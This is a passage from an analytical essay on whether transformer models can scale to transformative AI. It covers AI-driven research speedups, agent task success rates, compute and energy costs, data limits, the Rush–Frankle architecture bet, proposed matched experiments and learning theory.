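and with experiments unchanged, 2.5 times the progress needs 2.5² ≈ 6 times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra's final guess is about ten. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The two numbers agree suspiciously well, considering that one comes from a very simple model of research and the other from informal polls.

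OpenAI has published more detail about individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the research.

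Success rates in the table fall more slowly with task length than Ord's constant failure rate predicts. Under his formula, a 46% success rate should drop to 21% when task length doubles, but OpenAI measured 35%. Agents evidently also fail at many short tasks, for reasons other than length. This helps explain why the same agents can look impressive when judged at 50% reliability and poor at 80%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the stricter standard of 80% success. He estimates that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's measurements gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed outside contractors, and a specialist who already knows the project might work up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam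 attributes to the messiness of real work. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

His figures depend on adjustments for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and OpenAI's data are self-reported. But both come from the kind of work the third reading is about, so they are more relevant than another benchmark would be.

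### Has AI found a better architecture?

None of these reports names an architecture that an AI system discovered and a leading company then adopted. Anthropic told METR that its models mostly assist people rather than contribute on their own, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But if Anthropic's models had found a successor to the transformer, that is the kind of result the company would redact.

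The independent evidence is also discouraging so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and other models have since overtaken Opus 4.8. Still, the results fit METR's experience with AI-designed tests, where the models could produce complete designs that weren't useful.

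If AI is weak at choosing what to try, that limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of a project's time deciding what to test and judging what the results mean, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the speedup would be only fivefold unless AI also improved at deciding and judging.

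Compute especially limits the search for architectures, because small experiments can miss an advantage that grows with scale, like the transformer's over the LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much of the progress in methods works this way, with new algorithms becoming useful only at new scales. If so, a thousand automated researchers could generate plenty of candidates and still have to wait for runs large enough to tell which is best. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out compute having already been a tight bottleneck, but he still considers it plausible that compute will become one later.

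### How much compute would it take?

Cotra's 2020 estimates for training a brain-sized transformative model ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, the largest runs will reach the low end in about 2032 and the high end in about 2044. These dates only restate her range in years and don't account for better methods, which have reduced the compute needed for a given result.

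Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on measured progress. They extrapolate time horizons or benchmark scores or, like Cotra in her latest post, ask how fast AI is accelerating AI research. These methods have the advantage of starting from real systems, but they leave implicit the assumption that somebody can supply the compute, which was explicit in 2020.

That assumption could require a great deal of electricity. If a data centre gets 10¹² useful operations from each joule, a run of 10³¹ operations takes 10¹⁹ joules. Spread over 100 days, that is about 1.2 million megawatts, or roughly a third of the electricity the world generates over that period. If chips became ten times more efficient, the share would fall to about 3%, which is still the output of more than 100 large power stations.

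Frontier AI companies' revenue has been growing fast enough to pay for many more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of these companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue alone had been growing about tenfold a year. That rate can't last long, because it would take Anthropic from roughly $10 billion in 2025 to $100 trillion in 2029, close to the present output of the whole world. Growth would have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster, and people disagree about whether it will.

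The supply of text is a tighter limit for pretraining. According to the curve fitted to the Olmo transformers, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes 27 times as much text. Olmo 3 would have to go from 5.9 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion, more than four times what Qwen3 used.

Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the model generates its own attempts, but longer tasks give less feedback per dollar. An attempt at a 100-hour task may take 100 times as many tokens as an attempt at a one-hour task, and if the scorer only marks the final result, both yield a single score. Developers can score intermediate steps instead, but only if someone knows which steps are good.

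Using the models is also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, far above the costs that Karnofsky's second route requires, and these agents still need a researcher to direct them. But prices fall quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest Astra beats the September version on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

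METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a shortage of new methods would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Ord looks further ahead and expects appreciable slowing from 2027. The two views are compatible, since a company can have enough chips for next year's models and still be unable to quadruple its supply every year after that.

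### When the trend holds and still isn't enough

A scaling law can be accurate and still not lead to transformative AI, because the compute needed may be unaffordable. Ord estimates that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that increase would take almost ten years. If the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, it falls 16-fold over the decade. A training run a million times larger than one that costs $1 billion today would then cost $62.5 trillion, which is about half the world's annual output and more than anyone would pay.

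Slower growth in compute would also slow other trends. Suppose time horizons double every four months, and that this depends entirely on compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would rise to about 14 months. Better methods would offset some of this slowdown, and METR's findings suggest methods are now improving faster, but researchers also need compute to test them.

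The choice of measure makes a similar difference. If the horizon starts at 12 hours at 50% reliability in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. If it starts at Naam's 16 minutes at 80% reliability in October 2026, it reaches a working year in early 2031 with the same doubling time, or in 2034 with the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured. All three dates assume unbroken exponential growth.

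Even a one-year time horizon might cover only work that a program can score. Running a laboratory also takes judgment, such as deciding that a line of research isn't worth a year. If models keep improving at work that can be scored while their judgment improves slowly, they could automate most of a company's software development and still depend on people to decide what to build. The growth in time horizons would then overstate how close they were to replacing AI researchers.

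## What evidence would settle the question?

Neither the growth in time horizons so far nor a future slowdown would settle whether transformers are enough for transformative AI. If a company trains one that transforms the economy, that will prove they are. But if a transformer fails, defenders of the architecture can always say that a larger one, or the same one trained on better data, would have succeeded.

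One failure may therefore be very weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that some transformer trained with between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations, the range of Cotra's 2020 estimates, would be transformative. She thinks training is equally likely to first succeed in each tenfold step of that range, and gives the other 20% to the view that no transformer would be transformative. A failed run at 10³² operations eliminates one of the seven steps, which lowers her confidence only to 77%. After a failure at 10³⁵, it is still 63%. Someone who had expected success at the low end of the range would have to lower their confidence much more.

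A success has limits as evidence too. If a hybrid reaches transformative AI first, that doesn't show that a transformer couldn't have, because a transformer might have needed only a few more months of growth in training budgets.

A claim about what will happen is easier to test than one about what could happen. It has to specify an architecture, a compute budget, the additions allowed and a date. For example, an optimist might predict that by the end of 2031, a network that moves information between tokens only by attention will complete at least half of a set of AI research projects that would each take a skilled team a year. Its training could use at most 10³⁰ operations in total. It could write out its reasoning, save files and run code, but nobody could help it. If no network has done this by the deadline, the forecast was wrong, but transformers might still be able to scale to transformative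 AI.

### A bet about "transformer-like" models

The best-known bet on the subject shows how hard such claims are to word. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, made it with Jonathan Frankle, later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

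Rush explained his side in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He had bet against transformers because S4, an early linear RNN, was doing well on various tasks, and because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he already expected to lose. A very large training run takes years of planning, which discourages risky changes, and chip makers design hardware for the architecture that works now, which makes alternatives harder to try. Frankle's reasons are less well documented. According to TubeGraph, which summarises podcasts, he had seen many proposed tweaks to early transformers bring little improvement, and concluded that the original design was already hard to improve on.

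In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance, up from 90% in an earlier reading. In April 2026, the Manifold market was at 64%. Few people took part in either, and doubt about the wording may explain some of the gap. One Manifold trader asked how hybrids would count and got no clear ruling. Another said Rush had told them that mixtures of experts count as transformers if the experts are transformers.

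Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which resolved to "no" at the end of 2024, used a stricter test. It counted a new method as a replacement only if the method had no attention layers, scaled better than transformers and was in use in several leading models. The two wordings treat the same model differently:

| Leading model on the day | "Transformer-like" under the bet? | A replacement under the stricter wording? |
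|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | Yes | No |
| Mixture of experts built from transformers | Yes, by Rush's reported answer | No |
| Attention in a quarter of the layers, recurrence in the rest | Unclear | No |
| Attention layers trained to turn noise into text step by step (diffusion) | Unclear; Rush wasn't sure | No |
| Recurrent layers only | Presumably not | Yes, if it also scales better and others adopt it |

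Frankle's bet with Rush ends on 1 January 2027. Frankle will probably win, since no leading model is known to work without attention. But the companies with the best models don't publish their architectures, so he and Rush can't check whether those models use attention.

Neither result would be strong evidence about transformative AI. A transformer could have the best score on every language benchmark and still be unable to run a research project. If a recurrent network led by one percentage point instead, transformers might still become transformative a few months later. If Rush is right about planning and hardware, transformers could win the bet even if a better design already exists.

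### Matched runs, from text to long tasks

The most informative experiment would train a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid on equal compute, put all three through the same reinforcement learning, and measure how long a task each can complete. Existing comparisons measure only the loss or performance on tests with short answers. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) note in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* that developers hadn't clearly shared systematic comparisons even of the ways to combine transformer and recurrent layers in a hybrid.

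Suppose researchers train each design at five compute budgets, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations. They train it twice at each budget, because a small difference between two runs may be luck. All designs get the same text and practice tasks, and the same compute per attempt during testing. A network that uses less compute per token could then write more reasoning, as it could in real use.

Each design also needs suitable settings. In an ordinary transformer, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe maximal update parameterization in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. This method rescales the learning rate and the starting weights with the network's width, which keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. Researchers can then tune a small model and copy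 its settings to a large one. They would have to check that this works equally well for the recurrent layers, or the experiment might only show which design was better tuned.

If Branwen is right, the three curves should be parallel, with one design perhaps saving a constant share of compute. If Mozer and colleagues are right about recurrence, designs with it should pull ahead as tasks get longer. People who think a different way of learning is needed would expect all three curves to flatten well before tasks that take months.

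Such differences should be large enough to detect. If time horizons double every four months only because compute grows 4.1-fold a year, they grow roughly as compute to the power 1.5. If two designs had equal time horizons at the smallest budget, but one's exponent were a tenth higher, its horizon would be about four times as long as the other's at the largest budget. Mistakes in estimating how long the tasks take people would matter less than in METR's chart, because all the designs would be tested on the same tasks.

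If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, the 30 runs would cost about $7 million, not counting tuning and the work of writing the tasks. The largest runs would use about four times as much compute as Olmo Hybrid's main training. But models of that size can do only short tasks, so the researchers would have to extrapolate from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take months. One run of each design at 10²⁷ operations would reduce that problem but would cost $3 billion, which only a few companies could afford.

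### Tasks that can always get harder

A cheaper approach is to test models of several sizes on tasks that researchers can make harder without limit. For state tracking, they would find the number of changes at which a model's accuracy falls to half, and plot it against training compute, with and without written reasoning. In principle, a transformer with 32 layers could follow billions of swaps, so researchers can't predict the curve from the theorems alone. A critic of the architecture should expect the curve without written reasoning to stay nearly flat because training doesn't find the solution, while an optimist should expect it to keep rising.

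Most existing tests require a model to track a fixed set of things, such as five cups or five variables. Li and Merrill point out that these tests become uninformative once the designs can solve them. Their alternative, so far only a proposal, is "discourse state tracking", in which the text keeps introducing people, objects or variables and changing how they are related. A program could write a story in which guests arrive, swap keys, lend each other money and leave, followed by a question about who can open the cellar. The program also generates the answer, so nobody has to mark the tests by hand, and it can make the next story twice as long.

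Developers could also get evidence from ordinary training runs. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, considers a single overall loss too coarse a measure for comparing transformers with hybrids. Li and Merrill recommend also reporting the loss on chosen groups of tokens, such as those that repeat earlier text. This takes almost no extra work, because developers already compute the loss at every token.

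Novelty is harder to test, since a task stops being new once developers train for it. Researchers would need unpublished games, like those in ARC-AGI-3 but with new rules each time, and a family of models that differ only in scale. If models can't really learn unfamiliar rules, larger models should need about as many moves, relative to a person, as smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra's results already count against the strongest version of that claim, but we don't know how much of its improvement came from scale.

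Games also don't test whether a model can choose a good research question. To test that, researchers could collect a hundred proposed experiments, half from models and half from people, hide who proposed each one, and run them all. If each experiment costs $20,000, the total would be $2 million. The closest existing evidence comes from much smaller studies, such as METR's attempt to have models design new tests of AI.

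### How much a model learns from little data

Amodei and his critics agree that models need far more data than people do, but disagree about whether that prevents models from doing people's jobs. The experiments should therefore measure how efficiently a network learns both from scratch and after its main training.

For learning from scratch, researchers could train several designs on 10 million, 100 million and a billion words, changing only the architecture in some runs and only the objective or optimiser in others. The Olmo curves give an idea of how large an improvement they would need to find. Olmo 3 learned from about 45,000 times as many words as the 100 million that one estimate gives for a 13-year-old. To close that gap without a better exponent, a new design would have to reduce the coefficient B by a factor of

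45,000^0.22 ≈ 11

The Olmo hybrid reduced it by 12%. But a small test, such as ten passes through 100 million words with a 100-million-parameter model, would cost less than a dollar at the price assumed above, so anyone with a promising design can run one. The BabyLM Challenge already runs tests of this kind. A steep curve at that size would still have to persist in larger models.

Researchers could test learning after the main training by inventing a job that no training text describes, such as keeping accounts for an imaginary firm with its own codes and exceptions. They would count the corrections a model needs before it gets 95% of the entries right, then test it again a month later, after it has done other work. Repeating this with progressively larger models would show how the number of corrections changes with scale. If Amodei is right, the number should fall until it is below what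 a new employee needs. If critics such as Sutton are right, it should fall little for work unlike anything in training, or the model should forget the job by the second test. Hiring people for comparison might cost more than the models, since paying 50 people $5,000 each for a month would cost $250,000. No published experiment has measured how the number of corrections changes with scale for several architectures.

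### Forecasts from inside a network

Interpretability researchers could also use the mechanisms they find in small models to register forecasts about larger ones, as the two-path account of addition would allow. Someone else would make a rival forecast by extending the curve of the small models' scores. Without the rival forecast for comparison, a correct forecast based on a mechanism might mean only that performance was improving smoothly.

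Forty forecasts on different tasks would be enough to see whether studying mechanisms or extending curves predicts better. Those who think networks rely on rules of thumb should predict failures where the rules are sparse, and those who expect general algorithms should predict that the failures disappear. If the forecasts from mechanisms are no more accurate than the extended curves, looking inside networks isn't yet helping anyone predict how they scale. The cost would be mostly salaries, perhaps a year's pay for a few researchers, because some developers publish the same model in several sizes. Nobody has yet used a mechanism in small models to forecast a failure in a larger one.

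### What companies would have to disclose

All of these tests would tell us less about the systems people use if companies kept their architectures secret. A company could help a great deal by answering a few questions about each new model without publishing its weights:

1. What share of the layers use attention, and does anything else carry information between tokens?
2. Does the model pass any hidden state from one step to the next, apart from stored keys and values and the text it writes?
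3. How much of the training compute went to predicting text, and how much to reinforcement learning?
4. Which of these answers changed since the previous model?

The answers would show which side of the dispute the leading systems' results support. Developers could easily answer the questions, but the answers might help competitors. An independent assessor could review the answers in confidence and confirm only whether a model meets an agreed definition of a transformer. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that companies will sometimes allow such access, though they may restrict what the assessor can publish. For now, only developers that release their weights disclose this much.

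### What theory could add

Theory could reduce the asymmetry between success and failure, because it can cover networks of sizes that nobody has trained. The theorems on five cups already cover what such networks can represent, but there is no comparable theory of what they would learn in training.

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. It would start from the training procedure and make quantitative predictions about averages, such as the loss, instead of following every weight. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

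Theorists can calculate exactly how simplified networks learn. If they remove the nonlinear steps from a deep network and choose its starting weights suitably, it learns the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first.

Theorists can also describe networks more simply by treating them as infinitely wide, much as the gas laws become exact for infinitely many particles. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, an infinitely wide network either keeps its internal features almost fixed during training or learns new ones.

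Their third argument is that some measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best-known example, but another is easier to explain. In a valley of the loss with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by

1 − ηs

If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01, this factor is below −1 and the network overshoots further at every step. When researchers trained three architectures on small photographs, using all the data at each step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near there. Theorists can largely explain why the curvature stops rising there, but not why it rises.

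Their fourth and most practically useful piece of evidence is the method for copying settings from small models to large ones. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon compared it to testing a scale model of a bridge, which works only if you know how the strength of the materials changes with size.

The last argument is that different networks often end up alike. Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when researchers match their compute, data and training methods. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This supports Branwen's view that the choice of architecture matters fairly little. But the similarity between networks' internal representations depends partly on how researchers measure it, and the recurrent and attention-based networks in state-tracking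 tests didn't end up alike.

Simon and colleagues say that a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws is whether it can predict the exponents before training. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings. To pass the test for architecture, a theory would have to start from a description of the text and two networks and derive, for instance, the compute exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers and LSTMs. The theory of many small tasks, which Simon's co-author Eric Michaud helped develop, implies that architecture can't change the exponent, but Simon and colleagues leave open whether architecture and optimiser affect it.

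The Discretization Hypothesis is a conjecture that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, and that being finite generally makes them worse. If this were true of transformers, and a theorist proved that the infinite version can't learn some skill from a given kind of training, larger transformers trained that way would be very unlikely to learn it either. No single experiment can provide that kind of negative result, so the hypothesis would be especially useful here. However, nobody has made it precise, let alone proved it, and one clear case in which being finite gives a general benefit that nothing else provides would refute it.

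There are good reasons for doubt. Josh Albrecht, a co-founder of Imbue, said in the same interview that practitioners have long regarded theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon and colleagues discuss several objections, including that decades of work have produced no such theory and that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. They answer that researchers now have far more successful networks to measure, and that partial theories can be useful before a complete one exists. Both answers are reasonable, but they make a stronger case for a theory of parts of deep learning than for the title's confident claim. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that even for the copying of settings, the mathematics concerns very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

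A complete learning mechanics might still not settle the question. Simon and colleagues place it furthest from the study of what models can do, with interpretability in between. It might predict a transformer's loss at 10³⁰ operations to three decimal places, but researchers would still have to connect loss with ability to tell whether that transformer could run a laboratory.

### Weighing a result

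The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely that transformers with added training and tools will be enough for transformative AI and that they won't. A new transformer then gets the top score on a difficult benchmark. If the probability of that result was 0.9 on the first view and 0.7 on the second, the chance that transformers are enough becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

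The result looks impressive but hardly changes the bet, because both views predicted it.

Now suppose the matched runs show the transformer's time horizon levelling off over three tenfold increases in compute while the hybrid's keeps growing. If that had a probability of 0.05 on the first view and 0.5 on the second, an even bet becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Cancelling this out would take about nine benchmark successes like the first, and they would have to be independent, which results from similar models on similar tests are not. If the transformer's horizon did not level off in this way, the chance would rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. This test could therefore lower the chance that the optimists are right by more than it could raise it, but either result would change that chance more than another high score would.

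People will disagree about the probabilities as well. A critic might say that the benchmark result also had a 0.9 chance under the second view, in which case it isn't evidence for either view. Both sides should write down their probabilities before the result arrives, because afterwards they will be tempted to decide that their own view had predicted it.

### Disputes that would remain

These tests would not settle some disagreements, including whether a hybrid counts as a transformer and whether a transformer was enough if it helped people design its successor.

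A related difficulty is that researchers could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether transformers were enough. A Manifold question about whether transformers are enough for AGI resolves to "no" if additional breakthroughs were "essential", and relies partly on statements by leading researchers to decide this. Suppose the first AGI uses a recurrent layer that reduces its training cost by 40%. One researcher could call the layer essential because the company couldn't have afforded the system without it, and another could call it a convenience because a richer company could have.

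Even whether transformative AI has arrived could depend on the definition. Suppose AI raises world economic growth to 10% a year, which would double the economy about every seven years. That is more than three times the present rate, but far below the 32% in Cotra's definition. Some people would say that transformers had produced transformative AI, and others would disagree.
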